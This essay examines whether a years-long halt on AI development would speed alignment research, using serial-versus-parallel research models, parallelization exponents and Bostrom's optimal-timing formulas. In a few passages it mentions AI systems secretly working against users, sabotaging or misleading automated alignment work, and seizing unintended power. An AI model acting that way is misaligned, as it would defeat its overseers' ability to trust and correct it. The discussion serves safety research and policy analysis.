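# Would more years solve AI alignment? The returns to extra calendar time in alignment research

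## What extra years are supposed to buy

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. The hardest case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and researchers do not agree on any method for aligning one. Some therefore want an enforced halt to building more capable AI systems while alignment research continues.

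Many people outside the field want something similar. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable. Its initial backers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and by July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the technical problem for two decades, argues in *The Problem* that the halt would have to be long, because finding a way to align superintelligence could easily take several generations of researchers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, members of MIRI's governance team, have drafted a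 treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might still be too short.

These proposals assume that researchers would use the extra years to learn more about alignment. If people stopped building more capable AI for ten years, how much closer would researchers be to aligning a superintelligence?

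### Time and the other inputs

Of the inputs research needs, a halt directly supplies only calendar time, meaning the years that pass, however many people are working. Research also needs enough people, the right abilities among them, money, and computing power. Alignment research in particular needs access to AI models capable enough to show the problems it studies. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes alignment efforts that fail because they run out of time from those that have the time but invest too little computing power, staff and money.

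The usual unit of research labour, the researcher-year, hides this difference. It is one person working full time for one year, so ten people working for a year and one person working for ten years both count as ten researcher-years, though they may achieve very different things. Suppose the goal is to find a training method that keeps a model honest, and each experiment takes one person four months. Either arrangement allows thirty experiments. The lone researcher runs them one after another and can use each result to design the next, while the team runs them in three rounds of ten.

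Serial work consists of research steps that can begin only when earlier steps are finished, so adding people does not shorten it. Parallel work can be divided among many people and done at once. If finding the answer takes twelve experiments, each of which makes sense only after the previous result is known, the lone researcher finds it in four years, but the team cannot find it in its one year, even with a thousand people. If the answer is instead one of thirty candidates that anybody could have listed at the start, the team is certain to find it within the year, while the lone researcher may need all ten years.

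Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the general reason why doubling the number of researchers doesn't necessarily double progress. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least make the same goods twice, but two research teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. In his example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

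Trammell sees two such limits in AI research. Some computations in an experiment must wait for earlier ones to finish, so more chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but only technical advances such as faster chips shorten any single experiment. Researchers also have to divide up the work, avoid repeating each other and combine what they find. Money therefore cannot fully replace time. But he also thinks that a shortage of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit in the past, which is a reason not to assume too quickly that a field as young as alignment already has more researchers than it can use.

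How much of alignment is serial is a matter of dispute. Nate Soares of MIRI, writing as Soares, in *A note about differential technological development*, puts theoretical work at the serial end: understanding what minds and optimisation are, or finding the right concepts for thinking about them. At the parallel end he puts a large army of people studying the first artificial mind with good tools for seeing inside it. Much present work falls somewhere between, and his rule of thumb is that the closer it comes to observing how current systems behave, the better it divides. (He also attaches numbers to a toy version of the problem, with a large parallel part and a small serial one.)

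He expects long stretches of serial work because of the history of mathematics and physics. In the worst case, he argues, a field has to wait for a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished framework and are young enough to replace it. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* cites two of his examples, Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. In each case, one researcher needed a handful of years in a row.

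A research area can also include both serial and parallel work. One reader of Soares's note gave the example of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Finding a good way to interpret a given kind of network may be serial work, but once the method exists, many people can apply it.

MIRI does not believe that a well-funded crash programme would solve alignment, because too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and the programme's organisers would need the same skill to identify those experts. This is a reasonable objection to relying on money, but it is a weaker argument for relying on time, because ten more years would help only if the field learned to recognise a good answer in that time.

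### A better order, a gradual path, a later date

Slower development can help in three ways, and people who favour it often have different ones in mind.

Extra time can allow a protective technology to arrive before the dangerous one it guards against. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea "differential technological development", which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up the ones that reduce their hazards. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, supports the aim but doubts that anyone can reliably say which technologies are which. A missile shield, for example, protects a country but also lets it strike first with less fear of retaliation. Bostrom's paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because he thought it would help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few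 people would classify it that way now.

Slower development can also mean that capabilities rise in smaller steps. This gives more chances for a limited accident to serve as a warning, and it lets researchers do more of their work when they already have a fair picture of what the dangerous system will look like. A long wait followed by one large jump would not provide these benefits.

The dangerous technology can also simply arrive later, with more work done in the meantime. This is the benefit that a ten-year halt promises most directly. It overlaps with the question of order, which includes whether an alignment method comes before superintelligence. But faster alignment research could achieve that order without a delay, and a delay does not guarantee it. For this purpose, the extra years help only if researchers would eventually find a method, but not in time without the delay.

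Some of the value of extra years has nothing to do with alignment. Scher and colleagues argue that even if alignment turned out to be quick, governments would probably want years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. Those may be good reasons for a halt, but they don't help us estimate how fast alignment research would go during one.

### Two standards for "solved"

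The number of years needed depends heavily on what counts as success. The higher standard is a method that people can trust for superintelligence itself. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines a solution as building superintelligent agents, safely drawing out their main useful abilities, and gaining the main benefits of superintelligence, without AI systems seizing power that nobody meant them to have. He does not require the solution to work for the most powerful AI that could ever exist, or to keep the world safe for good. He expects the first safe superintelligence to help with both. He describes a halt as "avoiding" the problem, because nobody builds the agents.

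Even this version may need a lot of calendar time, because people have to find a method and then establish that it works. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for ending their halt, including a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment-related problems and an established consensus that the methods for superintelligence are effective. A larger budget can't shorten the years needed to build that record. MIRI raises a further difficulty that waiting can't remove. A theory of how a superintelligence behaves when it could really take over can't be fully tested until a superintelligence is in that position.

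The lower standard is an AI system trustworthy enough to take over the research. Carlsmith calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he adapts from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. It means AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at or above the level of the top human experts. He argues that this is the better target because building it is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and it would give people fast expert help with the remaining work. People might also be able to build the MVP but never an aligned superintelligence on their own. The argument seems right, but it shows only that the MVP is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, and the MVP could still be very hard.

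According to Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, the handover would require AIs that are not secretly working against their users and that do good work on confusing, open-ended questions where people cannot effectively check the output. They need not be perfect at the start if they are good enough to make their successors better aligned and wiser. Such systems might run more than thirty times faster than humans, so most of the calendar time at stake falls before the handover. The essay calls a rushed handover hugely risky and more time beforehand "highly preferable".

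Others doubt that it is safe to stop at the lower standard. Scher and colleagues think that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and that stronger ones would be more dangerous themselves. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) adds that the research could go wrong even without sabotage, if AI agents produced a persuasive but mistaken case that a dangerous system was safe.

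Scher and colleagues want their halt to begin before anyone creates AI that could automate AI research. An alignment MVP would very likely be such a system. During such a halt, people could study how to make an MVP trustworthy, but they could not build one until the rules changed, so humans would still do most of the research. If the halt began later, the existing models would be more capable, which would make them more helpful to researchers but also more dangerous.

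### What a halt stops and what it leaves running

The mildest kind of halt stops only the training of more capable models. Existing models stay in use, researchers can examine them freely, and developers could in principle move staff and chips from building new models to studying existing ones. A year of such a halt might give alignment research more people and computing power as well as more time.

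Scher and colleagues propose much stricter limits, based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, used to train a model. Their draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller runs. For further training of existing models, the ban starts at 10²³. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. People could still use today's models and build narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

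The draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms, because that research would weaken a limit on training runs. By the estimate used in the draft, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued through a ten-year ban on large training runs alone, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and a permitted run at the end could match one of roughly 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the start. A ban that still allowed algorithm research would therefore probably not halt AI progress for the full ten years.

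But the same restrictions would also limit alignment research. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Researchers could still study it, but they could not train another model differently with that much compute to see whether it was better aligned. Many alignment techniques are training methods, and above 10²² FLOP the draft allows only methods on an approved list. A new technique would have to be added to the list before anyone could try it at that scale. The restrictions are meant to be as narrow as possible, but how much researchers gained from an extra year would depend partly on how quickly officials approved such requests.

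Under either kind of halt, the most capable models available to researchers would stay the same. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, has conceded that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models are not yet really superhuman. MIRI likewise holds that many of the problems relevant to superintelligence do not naturally appear in weaker systems. If researchers need to observe those problems to make progress, a tenth year with the same models may teach them little. If they instead lack concepts and theory, as Soares suspects, access to more capable models matters much less, and the later years could be worth as much as the early ones.

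Five kinds of evidence bear on which of these is closer to the truth, but none is decisive alone. Formal models of research and delay take the disputed quantities as inputs. The growth and output of the alignment field so far and the history of other sciences both come from conditions unlike a halt. Experiments in which AI agents do alignment research can score only work that people know how to check. Experts who estimate the years needed are estimating the length of a task that nobody has completed.

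## Models of research that more people cannot speed up

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked whether slower economic growth would improve the world's chances of getting safe AI, and he thought it probably would. Work on safe AI seemed to him more mathematical and more dependent on insight, whereas people could put together an unsafe AI from many separate pieces. He also thought unsafe AI would benefit more from computing power. Economic growth brings more researchers and computers to both kinds of work, but it helps safe AI less if that work is harder to divide. Slower growth would also delay unsafe AI, and Yudkowsky said he would prefer worlds in which it arrives by default in 2055 to worlds in which it arrives in 2035.

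He thought "serial research depth" was most likely to run short, meaning the chain of steps that have to follow one another before anyone has a good enough theory of how an AI could keep improving itself without becoming unsafe. He did not say how long the chain was. He wrote in the comments that eighty years would be good news but would not make him relax.

Yudkowsky also gave odds for the argument there, in reply to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano had split the argument into five claims. He did not see how anyone could give any of them more than a 50% chance, and he put the chance that all five were true below 1%. Yudkowsky objected that almost anything, including a moon landing, looks improbable if someone lists enough steps that it supposedly requires. His own odds were 5:1 or 10:1 that the long-run future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI, and 10:1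 or better that economic growth makes a real difference to AI research. He gave only 2:1 to 4:1 for the claim about parallel work, which he called the main weak point. Yudkowsky did not multiply these odds himself, but if the claims are treated as independent, the argument has a chance of between 51% and 66%, far above Christiano's estimate. Neither had any data on how well alignment research can be split among people working in parallel. Yudkowsky added that the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not yet reject it.

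Yudkowsky also gave too little support for the step from "needs insight" to "divides badly". Suppose a theorist has a 1% chance each year of finding a crucial idea. Working alone, she would need a hundred years on average. If a hundred theorists worked independently, it would take about a year and a half on average for one of them to find it. Even if the solution takes three such ideas, each building on the last, they would need only about five years. More people help because each insight is partly a matter of luck, and they get more draws. But if everybody needs five years to absorb each new idea before looking for the next, the search takes ten years longer, however many people are hired. Yudkowsky's argument depends on delays of this kind.

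*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) makes a similar distinction for AI research in general. It asks how people could tell when a crash programme would be able to build AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board. Money speeds up a project more when there are several approaches to try at once, since one failure does not stop the others. It helps less when known sub-problems have to be solved in a fixed order. Slow feedback sets a separate limit. If a project depends on a test that inherently takes a year, adding people will not produce the result sooner.

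### A faster world and a longer wait

Katja Grace, another researcher, accepted Yudkowsky's other assumptions for the sake of argument and replied that economic growth should make research more serial. If the economy grows and the population does not, each person gets more done each year, which she likened to slowing down time. One researcher can then do in sequence what several people would otherwise have shared, and gets more done before a successor starts again from ignorance. Her examples were driverless cars and better coffee lids, both of which leave researchers more hours for other things.

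The number of serial steps that fit in a calendar year isn't fixed. In an online discussion of serial theory work, one participant suggested paying someone to cook and mow the lawn for the theorist, and keeping experts on call to answer her questions. If a proof takes three years at six hours of thought a day, and this help lets her think for eight, she finishes in two years and three months. Money has then sped up serial work without any need for a delay. But the hours in a day limit the saving, and this kind of help doesn't shorten a three-month training run.

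Christiano doubted that the overall speed of AI research mattered much. Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked him whether people should be happy if all AI research, both safety and capabilities, went 20% faster. Christiano answered that from an alignment perspective it would mostly just bring everything forward. He allowed for some secondary effects, such as how much computing hardware is available, but thought they were hard to reason about and probably small on net.

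A halt differs from a uniform speed-up because it stops research towards dangerous AI while alignment research continues. Suppose alignment would take 30 years and dangerous AI is 25 years away. If both kinds of research go 20% faster, alignment takes 25 years and dangerous AI arrives in about 21, so alignment still comes too late. If a ten-year halt delays only the dangerous AI, it arrives in year 35, five years after alignment is finished. Someone can therefore agree with Christiano about a uniform speed-up and still think a halt would be very valuable.

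This also means that the case for a halt requires fewer assumptions than Yudkowsky's argument about growth. He had to show that safe AI research is harder to divide among many researchers than unsafe AI research, since growth speeds up both. During a halt, the comparison with capabilities research doesn't matter, only how much alignment research gets done each year. The comparison matters again when people ask whether spending more money on alignment could achieve the same result.

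Another of Christiano's objections, which does apply to a halt, was that Yudkowsky's conclusion assumes safe AI requires solving a few definite theoretical problems that researchers can already partly see. He suggested that there might instead be two approaches to AI, one of which happens to turn out well and the other badly, or many approaches, so that people have to think in advance about which ones are safe. In some of these cases, he said, having more people working in parallel helps. His later description of the field leaves a good deal of room for parallel work. In *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he divided the open difficulties in alignment into three. One was the conceptual question of finding an approach that keeps working as AI systems improve, and he thought the other two were very well suited to experiments.

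### Four pieces of 25 years

Soares's toy example from 2022 puts numbers on the serial argument. In it, aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 are made up of five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 are made up of four 25-year pieces, none of which can be finished faster with more help. These four pieces are independent, so four people can work on them at the same time.

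Forty people finish the job in 25 years. Four of them take the four serial pieces, and the other 36 each complete five of the five-year pieces, which makes 180 pieces, or 900 researcher-years. A forty-first person can take over some of the parallel work but saves no time, because the serial pieces still finish in year 25.

| Researchers | Years to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 |
| 40 | 25 |
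| 80 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 25 |

Up to forty people, doubling the staff halves the time, just as it would if the work were perfectly divisible. Beyond forty, adding staff makes no difference. Researchers in a field of fewer than forty would therefore not notice that part of their problem was serial, because new recruits would still be speeding up the work.

Soares wrote the example to answer people who justify their work on AI capabilities by saying that it advances alignment even more. If human-level AI is 26 years away, the forty researchers finish with a year to spare. Now suppose that someone's capabilities research completes all 900 researcher-years of the parallel work but also brings human-level AI two years closer. Alignment then fails, because the serial pieces need 25 years and only 24 remain. Soares also considered the objection that few calendar years might remain once dangerous AI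 was close, but many more researcher-years, because the best minds and plenty of money would then turn to alignment. Soares replied that this seems to assume that alignment needs little serial work.

A halt reverses the trade, but the example doesn't make every halt useful. With at least forty researchers, a ten-year halt turns failure into success if they would otherwise have had between 15 and 25 years. If they would have had ten, the halt gives them twenty, and they still fail. If they would have had thirty, they didn't need it. This all-or-nothing result comes partly from the way the example is built, since it gives no credit for a half-finished serial piece. (In reality, half a theory might still reduce the risk, and a year late in the development of AI might be worth more than a year now. Other models deal with those questions.)

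The serial pieces stand for theoretical work that Soares thinks may have to wait for a new generation of researchers. If alignment needs three rounds of such work, he doubts they could be finished in five years, however large the field became. He quotes the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win when their opponents die, a claim that historians and economists can test. Soares chose the 25-year figure for the example, without measuring or deriving it, and said that it felt fast to him for work of this kind.

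The minimum time for a job is set by its longest chain of dependent work, which can differ between jobs with the same share of serial labour. *AI's most important number has never been measured* gives Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on parallel computing. If a fraction *f* of a job cannot be sped up at all, then speeding up the rest without limit makes the whole job at most 1/*f* times faster. A tenth of the labour in Soares's example is serial, so the law would seem to limit the speedup of his thousand-year job to a factor of ten, which leaves a hundred years. But his four serial pieces can run at the same time, so the job can be finished in 25 years, forty times faster than by one person working alone. If each of the four depended on the one before, the minimum would be a hundred years. If the same hundred researcher-years of serial work came as twenty independent pieces of five years,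 200 people could finish the whole job in five.

The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models people working with AI agents on tasks made up of many small decisions. A fixed fraction of those decisions are new to the agent and need human judgement, and this fraction corresponds to Amdahl's *f*. If such a fraction exists in alignment research, the time people take to make these decisions would eventually limit the gains from faster AI assistants. But the fraction is an assumption of the model, so the model gives no evidence about how large it is in alignment or whether it shrinks as agents improve.

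### Time as one factor among three

The opposite assumption is that time, people and talent are interchangeable. In a discussion about whether to do alignment research or work on delaying AI, one participant modeled total research as the number of researchers times how fast each one works times the years available. In this model, if 300 researchers have ten years, an eleventh year adds as much research as having 30 more researchers from the start, or making everyone 10% more productive.

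This model favours working to delay dangerous AI, especially when the field is large, because more researchers can use the extra time. An average researcher in a field of 300 contributes a three-hundredth of what the field produces in a year. If she spends the year working on delay instead, she matches that contribution by delaying dangerous AI by a three-hundredth of a year, or about 29 hours. In a field of 3,000, she would need to delay it by less than three hours.

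The same model gives much less support to the idea that a halt provides something money can't. In this model, a government that doubled the number of equally good researchers for ten years would get exactly as much alignment research as one that added a ten-year halt to the ten years it already had. The participant who proposed the formula did not take it quite literally. He expected two people working together to do more per person than one alone, but he expected the returns to fall steeply as more people joined.

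So the two models differ only for large fields. In Soares's example, people and time are interchangeable up to forty researchers. The simple product has no such limit, so anyone who applies it to alignment has to assume that the field is still below the real limit, whatever that is.

### How quickly the returns fall

Economists who study research usually assume something in between, with the speed of progress proportional to *R*^λ, where *R* is the number of researchers and λ is called the parallelization exponent. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed if λ is 1 and doesn't change it if λ is 0. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* describes the usual reason for choosing a value below 1 as "stepping on toes", meaning that people who work in parallel get in each other's way or make the same discoveries.

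For a task of fixed size, multiplying the researchers by some number *k* divides the time by *k*^λ. Even a moderate change in λ makes a large difference to what hiring can do:

| λ | Time needed with twice the researchers | Time needed with ten times the researchers | Researchers needed to halve the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 2 times as many |
| 0.7 | 62% | 20% | 2.7 times as many |
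| 0.5 | 71% | 32% | 4 times as many |
| 0.2 | 87% | 63% | 32 times as many |
| 0.1 | 93% | 79% | 1,024 times as many |

The last column shows how much extra hiring would substitute for a halt. Suppose a field has ten years before dangerous AI arrives, and a halt would extend that to twenty. To make the same progress without the halt, the field would need twice as many researchers at λ = 1 and four times as many at 0.5, and both might be affordable. At 0.2 it would need 32 times as many. A field of 300 researchers would have to grow to 9,600 straight away, and the newcomers would have to be as good as the people already there.

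Modellers have used λ mostly to forecast AI progress. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how quickly AI might come to automate the economy used an exponent of 0.7, and *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* found that a heavier penalty on parallel research, with everything else unchanged, added five years to the model's timeline. Even in that setting, the number's meaning is not entirely clear. One reader pointed out that its name suggests a penalty for doing research at the same time, while the mathematics seems to cover more. The 0.7 figure is also for hardware and software research, which has large markets and clear measures of success, so it may not hold for alignment.

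The formula also goes wrong at the extremes. It implies that, whenever λ is above zero, enough researchers can finish any task in any length of time, however short. At λ = 0.2, a task that takes 300 researchers thirty years would take 30 million researchers three years. It seems more sensible to say that the task cannot be done in three years.

### When ideas get harder to find

A field can also slow down because its easy discoveries are gone. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* describes how economists came to take this seriously. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, the economy's growth rate is proportional to the amount of research. Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that research had expanded enormously over the previous century while growth had not sped up. One possible explanation is that each further improvement takes more research than the last.

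Write *A* for the stock of knowledge in a field. The proportional growth of *A* in a year is then

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *R*^λ / *A*^β

where *c* is a constant and β says how quickly ideas get harder to find. As *A* rises, the same researchers increase it by a smaller percentage. Suppose that their number stays fixed and that the first doubling of knowledge takes five years. With β = 1, the next doubling takes ten years and the one after that takes twenty. With β = 2, they take twenty and eighty.

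*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies a model of this family to AI research and also concludes that a fixed workforce cannot sustain exponential growth. Automated researchers face the same problem. Making AI more capable raises the limit on what they can achieve, while making it more efficient lets the same computing power run more of them, which acts like population growth. A strict halt would probably hold back that growth too, because it would limit both chips and research into better algorithms. Alignment researchers could then keep making progress for a decade, but each year would add less in percentage terms unless more people joined.

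This sounds like an argument against waiting, but it tells just as strongly against hiring. If *R* stays constant for *t* years, the equation gives

*A*(*t*)^β = *A*(0)^β + β · *c* · *R*^λ · *t*

In this model, the number of researchers (*R*) and the time they have (*t*) affect progress only through the product *R*^λ · *t*. Doubling the time therefore has the same effect as multiplying the staff by 2, 4 or 32 (for λ = 1, 0.5 or 0.2), however hard ideas become to find. That difficulty (β) determines how much progress either change produces.

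λ and β are hard to distinguish from outside a field, because the same counts of people and papers can fit different values of both. If a field grows to four times its size and its yearly output of useful results stays the same, the newcomers may only be repeating what others are doing, so that λ is close to zero. In that case, waiting longer helps where hiring doesn't. Alternatively, λ may be 1 and each result may have become four times as hard to find, in which case an extra year is worth the same as a proportionate increase in staff.

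### A ceiling that can rise

In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the paper behind his report, Trammell deals with the formula's odd behaviour at the extremes by putting a ceiling on the research effort that a field can use at one time. The ceiling depends on "parallelization technology", his term for whatever lets people divide up research, carry it out at once, coordinate it and put the results back together. Effective research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that this technology can absorb. In a simplified version of the formula above, *R* becomes the smaller of *R* and a ceiling *P*.

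Suppose that a field can use at most 1,000 researchers. Growing from 300 people to 900 brings the full benefit that λ allows. Growing from 900 to 3,000 brings only the benefit of the first hundred people added. If better tools raise the limit by 5% a year, the field will be able to use about 1,630 people after ten years and all 3,000 after about 23. Trammell's limit depends on the tools that researchers currently have, whereas Soares's limit of forty people comes from the problem itself, and no tool in his example can change it.

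His example of a technology that raises the ceiling is Anthropic's "agent teams", which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more computing power at once. AI researchers might be easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and records without years of training. He expects this to raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. One reader of the paper expects that AI agents that remember and directly share their thoughts could eventually remove most of the coordination problem. The main limit would then be the time spent waiting on experiments.

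No budget is large enough to avoid that waiting by trying everything at once. Trammell calculates that a model with ten trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of ten trillion possible settings, even if each parameter could take only two values. Storing all of those models with today's technology would take up so much space that light could not cross it in many times the age of the universe. Researchers have to use early results to decide what to try next, so some of the work has to happen in order.

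Adding researchers also helps less when they all think alike. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI agents think less diversely than human teams, though he expects developers to make them more varied. Likewise, an alignment programme that trained a thousand people in the same few methods might have far fewer than a thousand useful lines of research.

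Trammell's main subject is the feedback loop that might follow once AI can do AI research: better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who find still better algorithms. The ceiling changes the outcome in one of three ways:

- If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the effective research effort, it makes no difference and progress accelerates as in the usual models.
- If it rises more slowly than the research effort, but still faster than the technology itself improves, progress accelerates more slowly.
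- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not keep climbing.

He does not claim to know which case is real. He calls the speed at which the ceiling rises an important empirical question that people have barely studied, and proposes measuring it in an experiment with growing numbers of AI agents.

None of this is specific to alignment, and applying it to alignment takes several further assumptions. The most important is that the field is close to the ceiling on how many good researchers it can use. If it could use 3,000 and has 300, the ceiling doesn't matter yet, and funding more researchers can achieve most of what a halt would.

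Researchers must also be able to recognise good results and combine them. In AI capabilities research, a team can often show that a method works by using it to train a better model. In alignment, people still disagree about what would count as progress on the hardest problems. Christiano said in the 2019 interview with Wiblin and Harris that the field was nowhere near having a mature method of inquiry that everyone expected to work. If this is still true, the ceiling may be quite low, and better ways of judging research would raise it more than faster computers would.

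The feedback loop also assumes that progress in a field produces more researchers for it. Better AI algorithms create more AI researchers, but a better understanding of alignment does not by itself create more alignment researchers. Trammell's three cases would become relevant if people trusted large numbers of AI agents to do alignment research. If a halt comes before such agents exist, the workforce grows only through hiring, and the ceiling rises only as people improve their tools and methods.

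### What would have to be true of alignment

For a ten-year halt to achieve something that money could not, at least one of three things must be true. The longest chain of dependent steps might take longer than the time researchers would otherwise have, but by no more than ten years. Or λ might be so low that nobody could find enough good researchers to match what ten more years would add. Or the field might already have as many researchers as it can use, or soon will. None of the models contains an estimate for alignment of the length of that chain, λ, or the number of researchers the field can use, and these values can't be derived from the models' equations.

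These descriptions also lead to different advice. If λ is low because researchers duplicate each other's work, better coordination would help straight away, with or without a halt. If the longest chain is mostly waiting for experiments, faster chips or smaller test models might shorten it. If it is theorists slowly learning to think in a new way, Grace's kind of help for individual researchers would speed it up a little, but most of the remaining time would still have to pass. Anyone who favours a halt because alignment is "serial" should be able to say which of these they mean.

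Trammell's paper suggests a way to test whether past research had to happen in order. Researchers could check whether each of a series of improvements in a well-defined task would have worked without the others. Different teams could have discovered improvements that work separately at the same time. If the improvements are useful only in combination, people probably had to find them in order. This test would be harder to run on alignment because it needs an agreed measure of how much each method helped. It would also cover only finished work, so it would miss Soares's 25-year pieces, if they exist.

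## Models of how long it pays to wait

The models described so far treat alignment as a task that researchers either finish in time or don't. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes instead that every year of work lowers the probability that launching a superintelligence ends in catastrophe. He weighs this benefit against the deaths from disease and old age that occur during the wait, which the other models leave out. He compares this to the choice of a heart patient deciding when to have a risky operation, who may get a better surgeon by waiting but may also die first.

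He begins with a choice between launching now and never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, he assumes medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching raises average life expectancy whenever the chance of catastrophe is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

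### Falling risk against ordinary deaths

The next version lets the launch date vary. Safety work cuts the risk by a fixed share each year, which is the rate of safety progress. If the risk today is *p*₀ and the rate is *g*, the risk after *t* years is

*p*(*t*) = *p*₀ · (1 − *g*)^*t*

With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the risk is 45% after one year and about 17% after ten.

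Write *m*₀ for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ for the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* for −ln(1 − *g*), the continuous version of the rate of progress. In Bostrom's model, the average person can expect the most remaining years of life if the launch comes after

*t*\* = (1/*r*) · ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

years. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't pay at all.

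In the same example, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but roughly half of them would have died in the launch anyway, so their deaths offset only a little over one point of the gain. In the tenth year the risk falls from 19.4% to 17.4%, a gain of about two points. Deaths that year offset about two points as well, because most of the people who die would have survived a launch. The formula balances these gains and losses and gives a best wait of 9.4 years.

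The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best wait for many combinations of starting risk and progress. These are the results for a starting risk of 50%, with the remaining risk worked out from the formula:

| Safety progress per year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 0.5% |

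Very slow and very fast progress both favour short waits. At 1% a year, the first year lowers the risk by half a point and costs more than a point, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. At 50% a year, the risk is down to about 3% after four years, and little remains to gain. With a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait that the formula gives at any rate of progress is about 9.6 years, at roughly 7.5% a year. Longer waits need a higher starting risk. At 99% and 1% progress, for example, the best wait is 35.5 years. (One entry in the original table is wrong. A reader who recalculated it found that a 95% risk with 1% progress gives 31.4 years, not 14.3, and the formula agrees.)

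A ten-year halt would therefore be close to ideal at 10% progress, pointless at 1%, and more than twice as long as necessary at 50%. Bostrom chose a wide range of rates, including some he calls perhaps unrealistically extreme, to show how the answer varies. He does not try to measure the actual rate.

The rate of progress also depends on the number of researchers and their budget, which the model doesn't represent separately. Suppose that doubling the number of researchers makes safety work 41% faster, as it would with a parallelization exponent of 0.5. Doubling them would then raise progress from 10% to about 14% a year, shorten the best wait from 9.4 to 8.6 years, and lower the risk at launch from 19% to 14%. More money would make the launch safer and slightly earlier, but the model can't be used to estimate how much progress a given sum would buy.

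The short waits also depend on the risk falling smoothly. In Soares's example, with its 25-year pieces of serial work, an unfinished theory doesn't reduce the risk. Suppose the risk stays at 50% until researchers complete a theory and then drops to 10%. With the same death rates, it would be worth waiting up to about 24.6 years for the theory, if everyone knew when it would be ready. A halt that ended a year before then would gain nothing. Someone who expects alignment to work like this can accept all of Bostrom's assumptions about death and medicine and still want a much longer halt than those in his tables.

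### How much distant years of life count

In the basic model, a year of life a thousand years from now is worth as much as a year of life next year. Many people care less about the distant future, so Bostrom adds a discount rate, ρ. The term *m*₀ + *r* in the formula becomes *m*₀ + ρ + *r*, which lengthens the best wait.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and an ordinary 40 years is worth about 18. A successful launch is then less than twice as good as never launching, compared with 35 times as good without discounting. People therefore have less reason to hurry towards a launch and more reason to protect the years they already expect.

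The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how much this matters for a starting risk of 50%:

| Assumption | 1% progress | 10% progress | 50% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | no wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.5% discount rate | 3.0 years | 10.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 5% discount rate | 55.7 years | 12.5 years | 4.0 years |
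| 3%, and life after launch is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| As above, with extra years worth less the more one has | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

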